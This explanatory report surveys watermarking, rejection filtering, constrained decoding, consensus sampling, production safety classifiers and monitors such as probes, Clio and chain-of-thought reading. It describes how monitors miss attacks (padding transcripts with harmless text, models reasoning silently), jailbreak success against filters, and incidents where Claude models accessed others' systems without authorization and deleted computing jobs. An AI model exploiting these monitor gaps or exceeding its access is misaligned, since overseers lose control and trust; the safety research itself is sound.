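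The other way is to compare the original distributions and draw replacements with fresh random numbers. This keeps as many drafts as before, but the replacements carry no watermark. TextSeal uses a second key for the replacements, which preserves some evidence but requires the detector to combine the scores from both keys.

*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the conflict as a curve showing the strongest possible watermark for each required level of efficiency. In the paper's method, the detector estimates which key produced each token.

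TextSeal2 avoids most of the conflict by reusing part of the random numbers from the draft. The Gumbel-max rule can be thought of as a race in which each token covers a distance of −ln(r) at a speed equal to its probability. Suppose the distances are 0.35 for "hot", 0.30 for "salty" and 0.90 for "thin". At the draft model's speeds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, "hot" finishes first, after 0.5 units of time. By then "salty" has 0.20 left and "thin" has 0.85.

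If the large model rejects "hot", the software runs a second race over these remaining distances. The two replacements are equally probable and so move at equal speeds, and "salty" wins because it has less distance left. The result is unbiased because exponential waits are memoryless, meaning that the time already waited doesn't change the distribution of the time remaining. The remaining distances are therefore as random as new ones, but they still depend on the key, so the replacement is watermarked too. Restarting from the full distances would bias the result, because "hot" tends to win when the other words have far to go.

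The full method checks a block of drafts together and uses a single race to decide where to stop and which token comes next. Sander and colleagues tested it with a 0.8-billion-parameter model drafting eight tokens at a time for a 9-billion-parameter one. The table gives the share of 200-token answers detected at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, with variety held equal.

| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding | Effect on tokens per round |
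|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | None |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | None |
| textGrain with a second key | 89% | 67% | None |
| textGrain, OpenAI's method | Not applicable | 84% | 5% fewer |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | None |

The last tokens of the rounds made up 37% of the text, which explains why the older methods lost so much when those tokens used a separate key. OpenAI's method detects nearly as well as TextSeal2 but loses some speed.

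TextSeal2 makes this comparison using its own implementations of the other schemes, and it reports the number of tokens per round but not the actual time saved. Hu and Huang's conflict still holds for methods that compare watermarked distributions, but in practice a provider can now keep the full acceptance rate and nearly all of the evidence.

### Choosing among finished answers

All of these methods need access to the model's token probabilities. A company that can only use someone else's model through an API can instead request N answers and use a secret key to choose which one to deliver. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) shows that the detection rate of any such scheme is at most N times its false positive rate.

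The proof takes only a few steps. The model produces the N candidates without using the key, so each is an ordinary unmarked answer. The detector flags any one of them with probability f, the false positive rate. The delivered answer is one of the candidates, so the detector can flag it only if it would flag at least one of the N. The probability of that is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so

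detection rate ≤ N × f

With 32 candidates and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 32% of marked answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it can catch at most 3.2%. Because the candidates are independent, the limit for N candidates and a false positive rate of f is lower still, at 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is 27.5% in the first case. Reaching 80% detection at a false positive rate of 1% would take about 160 candidates for every answer delivered, and the company would have to pay for all of them.

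The proof doesn't depend on how a candidate is chosen, so the same limit would apply to a rule that distorts the distribution. Token-by-token watermarks avoid this limit because they make a choice at every step. Two options at each of 200 steps give 2²⁰⁰ possible texts, far more than anyone could generate and compare.

Yossef and colleagues accept the limit for single outputs and combine evidence from several, such as all the images posted by one account. If each of B outputs is the best of N candidates, there are N^B possible batches, and the bound on the detection rate rises to N^B times the false positive rate. Five images with eight candidates each give 32,768 possible batches.

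The method groups the candidates by meaning and assigns each group a random number from the key. It then picks a group with the Gumbel-max rule, using each group's share of the candidates as its probability, and outputs a random member of that group. Averaged over keys, every candidate has the same 1/N chance of being output, so the output distribution stays unchanged. Because the random number depends on the meaning and not on the exact pixels, the mark can survive edits that preserve the content.

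With 32 candidates, a marked image scored higher than an unmarked one 92.0% of the time, rising to 100%, to the precision reported, for batches of ten images. With eight candidates from OpenAI's closed image model and batches of five, the figure was 97.8%. The method needs candidates that differ in meaning, which are harder to find than candidates that differ only in wording or pixels. If a prompt always produces nearly the same scene, all the candidates fall into one group and the key can't be used to choose among them.

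## Filtering by discarding and redrawing answers

A rejection filter works on finished answers and needs no access to the model's token probabilities. The software draws an answer, tests it and delivers it if it passes. Otherwise, it discards the answer and draws another from the same prompt.

### What redrawing does to the probabilities

Let P(y) be the model's probability of answer y, and let *a* be the total probability of all the answers the filter rejects. The software delivers an acceptable answer y on the first draw with probability P(y). It delivers y on the second draw with probability a × P(y), because the first draw must have failed, and on the third with probability a² × P(y). The sum over all draws is

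Q(y) = P(y) × (1 + a + a² + …) = P(y) / (1 − a)

Every accepted answer's probability rises by the same factor, so accepted answers keep their relative odds. In the soup example, where "hot", "salty" and "thin" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a filter that rejects "thin" raises "hot" to 0.625 and "salty" to 0.375, keeping the odds between them at 5 to 3.

Each draw is accepted with probability 1 − *a*, so the average number of draws is 1/(1 − *a*). That is 1.25 in the soup example, 1.001 for a filter that rejects 1 answer in 1,000, and 100 for one that rejects 99%. The total variation distance between the original and filtered distributions is exactly *a*, because filtering moves a total probability of *a* from the rejected answers to the accepted ones and makes no accepted answer less likely.

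Other rules achieve the same distance. If the software replaced every "thin" with "salty", the probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.5, which is also 0.2 away from the original. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence separates the two rules. For a new distribution R and the original P, it is

KL(R‖P) = Σ R(y) log₂ (R(y) / P(y))

It is never negative, and it is zero only if R and P are identical. Now let R be any distribution that uses only accepted answers. For those answers P(y) = (1 − a) × Q(y), and substituting this into the formula gives

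KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) + log₂ (1 / (1 − a))

The last term is the same for every R, and KL(R‖Q) is smallest only when R equals Q. Redrawing therefore produces the one distribution closest to the original among those that contain no rejected answers. In the soup example, its divergence from the original is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.37 bits for replacing "thin" with "salty".

The proof holds for any filter, however inaccurate. A filter that rejects every answer mentioning a chemical exactly preserves the relative odds of the remaining answers, as does one that rejects only weapons instructions. If 1 answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the others, then *a* is about 0.002 and roughly half of the discarded answers are harmless.

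### Refusals and retry limits

A provider can also refuse as soon as an answer fails, or redraw a limited number of times and then refuse. With a limit of R draws, the software refuses with probability a^R and delivers each accepted answer with probability

(1 − a^R) × P(y) / (1 − a)

The accepted answers still keep their relative odds, and none becomes less likely. If the model would never have written the refusal message itself, the total variation distance is therefore *a* whatever the limit, and the KL divergence is infinite because the filter makes a previously impossible answer possible.

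The choice of limit matters a lot when someone is attacking the model. Suppose a jailbreak makes 99% of answers harmful, and the filter misses 5% of the harmful answers and rejects no harmless ones.

| Policy | Refusals | Harmful answers delivered | Harmless answers delivered | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after one failure | 94.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Refuse after three failures | 83.2% | 14.0% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
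| Redraw without limit | 0% | 83.2% | 16.8% | 16.8 |

All three policies have a distance of 0.94, but unlimited redrawing delivers nearly 17 times as many harmful answers as immediate refusal, because every redraw gives the attacker another chance to get a harmful answer that the filter misses. On ordinary prompts, where harmful answers are rare, redrawing adds almost no risk and gives the user an answer instead of a refusal.

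Redrawing rejected answers can go wrong when the model also uses a watermark. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, the software would redraw the same rejected answer forever. Even a watermark that leaves some variety can bias the result. In the earlier two-key weather example, suppose the filter rejects "damp". The correct probability of "grey" is then 0.6/0.9, or 66.7%. If the software keeps the same key for every redraw, the average is 65%, because key B often produces "damp" and is then used again. Choosing a fresh key for each draw restores the correct probability.

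### Blocking individual tokens

Many services enforce rules on the output one token at a time. At each step, the software removes every token that cannot lead to an acceptable answer, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next token. Developers use this method for formats such as JSON and database queries because it produces a valid answer on the first attempt. A list of banned words works the same way.

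Token blocking and redrawing can permit the same answers but give them very different probabilities. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" or "No", each with probability 0.5, and the continuation is acceptable with probability 0.01 after "Yes" and 0.99 after "No". A draw is then acceptable with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5. Answers beginning with "Yes" contribute 0.005 of that, so with redrawing they make up 1% of delivered answers. Token blocking allows both openings because each has some acceptable continuation, so half the answers begin with "Yes", and the software then restricts those answers to the acceptable 1% of continuations.

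| | Answers beginning "Yes" | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing | 1% | 0.5 | 1.0 bit |
| Token blocking | 50% | 0.5 | 3.3 bits |

The total variation distance is the same because token blocking also takes probability only from unacceptable answers. But it redistributes most of that probability incorrectly, making acceptable answers that begin with "Yes" 100 times as likely as they were originally.

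Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a string of binary digits ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then enforced a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. Only 30% of the strings now ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have probability 1/17, but token blocking gives it 1/2.

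### Correcting the bias of token blocking

Token blocking would match redrawing if the software multiplied each token's probability by the chance that a normally sampled continuation would be acceptable. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. In the example, "Yes" would get a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 and "No" 0.5 × 0.99, which restores the odds of 1 to 99. But calculating this chance exactly generally requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

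Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns these chances from its own samples. It starts by treating every permitted token as certain to succeed, as token blocking does. After each sample, it records how much probability the blocked tokens had at each step and lowers its estimates for the openings that led to them. The estimates converge to the correct values, but convergence can be very slow. On one programming problem, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 for token blocking. On another, ASAp produced only 69 correct samples, compared with 363 for token blocking, because ASAp had barely begun to converge and token blocking's bias happened to favor the most likely program.

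*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) corrects the bias by comparing several weighted partial answers. At every step, the software multiplies each answer's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens permitted at that point. It periodically drops partial answers with low weights and copies those with high weights. If a single later token decides whether an answer is acceptable, answers beginning "Yes" end up with a weight of 0.01 and those beginning "No" with 0.99. The expected weights are exactly right, but a finite number of partial answers gives only an approximation.

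Computing Z exactly would mean checking every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Lipkin and colleagues instead draw a token, check it and, if it breaks the rule, remove it and draw again. The first valid token has the same distribution as under full token blocking. The software then continues until it finds a second valid token and estimates Z as

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (1 + total number of rejections)

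Suppose there are two equally likely tokens and only one is valid, so Z is ½. The estimate is 1 with probability ¼, ½ with probability ¼, and ¼ with probability ½, which averages to exactly ½.

Several other methods do some of the extra computation of redrawing to reduce the bias. *AdapTrack* (2025) backtracks during generation, depending on how much probability the constraint has ruled out. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from speculative decoding to reduce recomputation, but allows a little distortion.

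Ordinary speculative decoding does not remove the bias. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that standard systems that combine it with a grammar still sample from the token-blocked distribution. A provider can truthfully call its speculative decoding lossless even though the decoding preserves a distribution that the grammar has already distorted.

### Copyright protection by comparing models

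A filter normally needs a test for unacceptable answers. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, avoid needing one by comparing how likely different models are to produce the same answer. They split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any given work, at least one model has never seen it and could reproduce it only by accident, which is extremely unlikely for a long passage.

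The software draws an answer y from a third model, p, which may have trained on all the data. It keeps the answer only if

p(y) ≤ 2^k × q(y)

for both of the half-data models q, where k is a threshold chosen in advance. Otherwise it redraws. A memorized passage fails the test because p considers it far more likely than the model that never saw it does.

If a share ν of draws passes the filter, redrawing divides the probability of each surviving answer by ν. The probability of copying a work is therefore at most 2^k/ν times the probability that a model without access to the work would reproduce it. If that probability is 1 in a trillion, k = 5 and ν = 0.9, the bound is about 36 in a trillion. The filter changes the distribution by at most 1 − ν and needs about 1/ν draws, as in the general proof.

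Vyas and colleagues tested the method on an image generator after adding many copies of two pictures to its training data. The filter discarded 3.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 delivered images was a copy of either picture. The threshold k was 500, which allows a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ over the probability of generating a particular image by accident. They estimate that probability at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound on an exact copy remains below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. The bound is much weaker for images that are merely similar.

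*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still enable word-for-word copying. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it gives no protection when someone spreads the copying over many prompts. It also gives none when a single prompt draws on the work's uncopyrightable ideas.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to harmful models. They assume that at least s out of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm works in rounds:

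1. The software picks one of the models at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It computes the answer's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If an answer has probabilities of 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030 under the three models, the two lowest average 0.0225 and all three average 0.025. The software divides the first average by the second and accepts the answer 90% of the time. If the third model instead gives the answer a probability of 0.40, the acceptance rate falls to about 15%. The software never accepts an answer that only one model could have produced.

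In any round, the probability of delivering a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This cannot exceed the answer's average probability under the s safest models. Summed over all harmful answers and all R rounds, the overall risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of those s models. If their average risk is 1 in a million, ten rounds give a risk of at most 1 in 100,000. The bound holds for every definition of harm, and the software does not require the definition.

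The drawback is that the software sometimes abstains. If it accepts an answer with probability Z in each round, it abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R, the same formula as for a limited number of redraws. Z depends on the safe models' overlap, meaning how much probability they assign to the same answers. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The software could then abstain on up to 35% of prompts after ten rounds, and guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 44 rounds. Running 44 rounds would raise the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' risk.

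Overlap between models can be extremely small for long text, because two good models may word the same answer in many ways. Kalai and colleagues consider the method better suited to constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. The method also fails if a jailbreak works on all the models, and the risk accumulates over repeated requests.

The image experiment on consensus sampling used two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing among the three at random would have produced a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did so over 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, which made the conditions favorable. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could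 be as high as 12%.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes storing rejected answers to reduce abstention. If every round fails, the software randomly either abstains or returns one of the stored answers. This makes the system more useful, but the original proof does not cover answers that failed the test.

### Limits on what a filter can recognize

The guarantees for redrawing don't cover whether a filter can find the harmful answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that there are models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. Recognizing the harm can require a computation that the model has time to run but the filter does not.

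Ball and colleagues also describe settings in which no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even one that runs longer than the model. They use watermarks that survive rewording to extend the argument to filters that reword prompts instead of blocking them. A hidden instruction that survives in the same way would still reach the model.

These theorems show that hard cases exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, and some of their other results require the model to cooperate with the attacker. A filter may still stop most of the harm from ordinary users and known attacks. But the theorems rule out a general proof that an efficient external filter will catch everything, whatever model it is used with.

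### What production filters cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented filters for a commercial model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If the answer's score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer and doesn't draw another. This lets users see text immediately, whereas redrawing would require the service to hold back each answer until it was complete.

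The improved version guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. False refusals were more common on harmless chemistry questions, so a chemist would encounter them far more often than the average user.

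The software around a classifier can fail too. In tests of an earlier prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute that filtering requires. They first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with its prompt, since attackers had learned to get answers that looked innocent on their own. They then added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal values that the model computes anyway, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

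The table gives the results for each version. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
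| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% rate from 2025. Their table supports a more modest improvement, because the older design's refusal rate there was only 0.073%, and two other designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. The reduction in computation is much clearer. If the older design still added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

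The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the system running as a shadow deployment alongside the live service. It includes any justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals on that traffic was at most 1 in 2,000.

### Why rare false refusals matter in long tasks

A rate of 1 in 2,000 is negligible for someone who asks a few questions a day. An AI agent, however, may call a model hundreds or thousands of times to complete a single task. If each call has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of a wrongful block, and one block ends the task, the probability that a 1,000-call task stops is

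1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 = 39%

| Calls in the task | 1 wrongful block in 2,000 calls | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 9.5% |

Wrongful blocks are unlikely to be independent. If they all fell on the 5% of tasks that involve biology, at a rate of 1 in 100 calls, the overall rate would still be 1 in 2,000, but nearly every long biology task would stop. A provider should therefore report wrongful blocks by subject and by completed task as well as by call.

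Redrawing can help with some of these tasks. The next answer will probably pass if an unlucky choice of words triggered the filter, but every retry will fail if the prompt triggered it.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model, according to deeplearning.ai's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The service either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

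Rerouting flagged prompts to another model leaves the output distribution for unflagged prompts unchanged. For a flagged prompt, it replaces the whole distribution with the other model's, which changes the relative odds even among harmless answers. The total variation distance for that prompt is the distance between the two models' distributions, which can be close to 1 for long answers. If the service reroutes 1% of prompts, the average distance over all traffic is at most 0.01. However, a virologist whose questions all trigger the classifier gets every answer from the other model.

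Users may not notice the change unless the provider tells them. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's safety, disclosed that the system would weaken its answers without telling the user when it detected requests about advanced AI development. Researchers and developers objected within hours. Anthropic apologized and announced that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as Simon Willison recorded on his blog. The notice lets the user reword the request or use another service, though it doesn't improve the answer.

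Users can also turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's help page. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses a less capable model. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those flagged for biology, so a false positive can delay users and cost them money. Anthropic says it is working to reduce such errors, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

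## Monitoring that only reads

A read-only monitor records its results and sends nothing back to the software that chooses the tokens, so a false positive does not interrupt anyone. Anthropic's newest classifiers ran this way in their shadow deployment.

The proof that this leaves the output distribution unchanged is short. Suppose the model gives answer y with probability P(y), and the monitor then reaches verdict v with probability R(v | y). The probability of y and v together is P(y) × R(v | y). Adding this up over all possible verdicts gives

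Σ P(y) × R(v | y) = P(y)

because the verdict probabilities for any one answer add up to 1. The result also holds for a monitor that scores an answer while the model is still writing it. Each token's probabilities depend only on the weights, the sampling settings, the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the verdict enters into none of these.

Given the same random numbers, a model produces the same tokens whether a read-only monitor is on or off. This holds for any number of answers, so nobody could discover the monitor from the text, even with unlimited computing power. A distortion-free watermark, by contrast, preserves probabilities only on average over keys. Watermark detectors are also read-only monitors, because they score finished text.

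The proof requires four conditions:

- The weights and sampling settings stay the same. Compressing the model to free memory for a monitor would break this condition.
- The model receives the same prompt. A notice about the monitor changes the prompt, as does an instruction to write out more reasoning for the monitor to read.
- The software never stops, redraws or holds back an answer because of a verdict.
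- Nobody trains the model on the verdicts.

A monitor on the same hardware as the model might occasionally change a token through rounding, even if its verdicts never reach the sampler. The monitor can change how software groups requests, and the grouping affects how the hardware rounds the model's scores. A provider who promises bit-for-bit identical output has to test for this.

### When a verdict has consequences

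Providers usually monitor in order to act on what they find, and the guarantee lasts only until they do. Imagine two runs of an agent with the same random numbers, one in which verdicts can trigger an intervention and one in which they can't. The runs are identical until the first intervention, so for the complete sequence of steps

total variation distance ≤ probability of an intervention

If a monitor halts 2% of an agent's sessions, the distribution of complete sessions changes by at most 0.02, and the distribution of the first step doesn't change at all. But when the monitor halts a session, the user loses all the remaining steps.

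| Response to a verdict | Unchanged | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Record it for a reviewer | Everything | Nothing |
| Ban the user | Answers before the ban, and the output distribution for every prompt | Which prompts reach the model |
| Halt the agent | Steps before the halt | All later steps |
| Add a warning to the prompt | Answers before the edit | Answers after it |
| Train on the verdict | The current model | The next version |

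### Reading transcripts and written reasoning

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. It can run on a stored transcript, so users don't have to wait for it, but it is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a similarly capable model could double the cost of the service.

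Providers can save money by monitoring only a sample of exchanges. In a report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it monitors its own staff's use of the model. One monitor reads everything the model writes in the most common agent software, including its reasoning, but not the prompts. A second also reads the prompt, but it covers only a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent from that software takes an action. If an agent takes ten harmful actions, the chance that the second monitor reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, but if a single action is enough to do the harm, the chance is only 25%.

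The first monitor flagged 96% of conversations in a test where agents pursued a hidden harmful task, but only 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning. It sometimes missed cases where the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. The second monitor caught fewer harmful transcripts when they were longer. On one difficult benchmark, it caught 87% of them, but this fell to 63% after the testers added 200,000 tokens of harmless text at the start, and to 32% after they added another 200,000 at the end. Anthropic considers the last test less representative because in practice the monitor runs many times over a long transcript.

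Written reasoning is useful because a model may state a plan there before its actions look suspicious. But a model doesn't have to write down everything it computes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore miss more on its successor.

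### Looking for patterns across conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic built Clio to find such patterns (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A small model summarizes each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a larger model writes a title and description for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

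In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Clio has also revealed that other classifiers were wrongly flagging résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

Clio runs on batches of past conversations, so it can't give an immediate warning. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns that many conversations share. They don't automatically ban people for having conversations in a particular group, since some of those people may be innocent.

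### Probes on internal activations

Probes, such as the first stage of Anthropic's latest filter, read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than classifying the same prompts with a language model.

"Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini" describes probes trained to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Very long prompts were the hardest to classify. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a few high-scoring tokens barely change the average. For example, if each harmless token in a 900,000-token prompt scores −1 and ten tokens of an attack score 5, the attack raises the average by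 only 0.00007. A probe that used the highest score instead flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, because a long prompt has many tokens that could look suspicious.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
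| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks developed over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Kramár and colleagues combine these and other errors into one score that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. Lower is better, and Flash scores 2.04% and the probe 2.64%. In one caption, they write that the probes outperform language models, but these figures support only the more modest claim in their introduction, that the two perform comparably.

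Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases, and Flash classified prompts with intermediate probe scores. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. This work informed Google's later deployment of probes in Gemini.

These Gemini probes score only the prompt. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) also scores the answer, updating the score at every token. It has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the company Reflection AI. It keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score can rise as a request becomes clearer and fall if the model refuses.

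Alfano and colleagues trained and tested the probe on short chunks of agents' transcripts, each containing one request, action or explanation. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7% by reading the text. A language model labeled the chunks and skipped any it couldn't clearly judge, so the test probably excludes many of the hardest cases. The threshold also allowed the probe to flag up to 5% of harmless transcripts, though Alfano and colleagues chose difficult ones. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6%.

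Other tools translate a model's internal activity into readable text. According to Lindsey, such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defense. Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, now gives more priority to safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

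### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million conversations, 10 are harmful and the monitor finds 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the false positive rate. The second row uses the Gemini probe's rate on ordinary short prompts. The third uses the 5% limit from the Beam tests, though the actual rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic. In the last row, a second monitor rechecks every alarm, keeping 90% of the real ones and removing 95% of the false ones.

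| False positive rate | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.7% | 9 | 7,000 | 0.13% |
| 5% | 9 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1%, then a second monitor | 8 | 50 | 14% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the first setup takes 84 hours of work for every million conversations and the last takes about 5. With a single monitor, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million for half the alarms to be real. A tester would have to run the monitor on about 330,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

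Counting alarms by account can help detect repeated misuse. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1% and catches 90% of harmful conversations, an account with 100 harmless conversations has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of three or more false alarms, while ten harmful conversations would produce nine alarms on average. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a security researcher who asks similar questions every day could trigger the same false alarm each time.

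Anthropic's internal monitoring shows how heavily a provider may have to filter its monitors' flags before people review them. The two monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of the traffic they read. A further stage removed 95% of the second monitor's flags, and researchers then reviewed about 50 agent sessions a week by hand, drawn from both monitors. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, this stage passed on four. With only five transcripts, the true share of such attacks it passes on could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The stage also discarded two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because it prioritizes more dangerous behavior.

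### Late discovery and private conversations

Even with a perfect read-only monitor, a model can cause harm before anyone responds, and the delay can be long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment.

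Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a fourth incident from January, which staff found only in August while assembling transcripts to share with the evaluation organization METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. The records had existed all along, but the routine monitoring that Anthropic described for Mythos Preview didn't cover most evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

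Monitoring also lets software, and sometimes people, read private conversations. Clio's ordinary analyses discard small groups of conversations and use another model to check the descriptions for private information. Its safety investigations omit both protections so that authorized staff can identify the accounts involved. Tamkin and colleagues also note that reviewing conversations by hand can expose staff to repetitive and distressing material.

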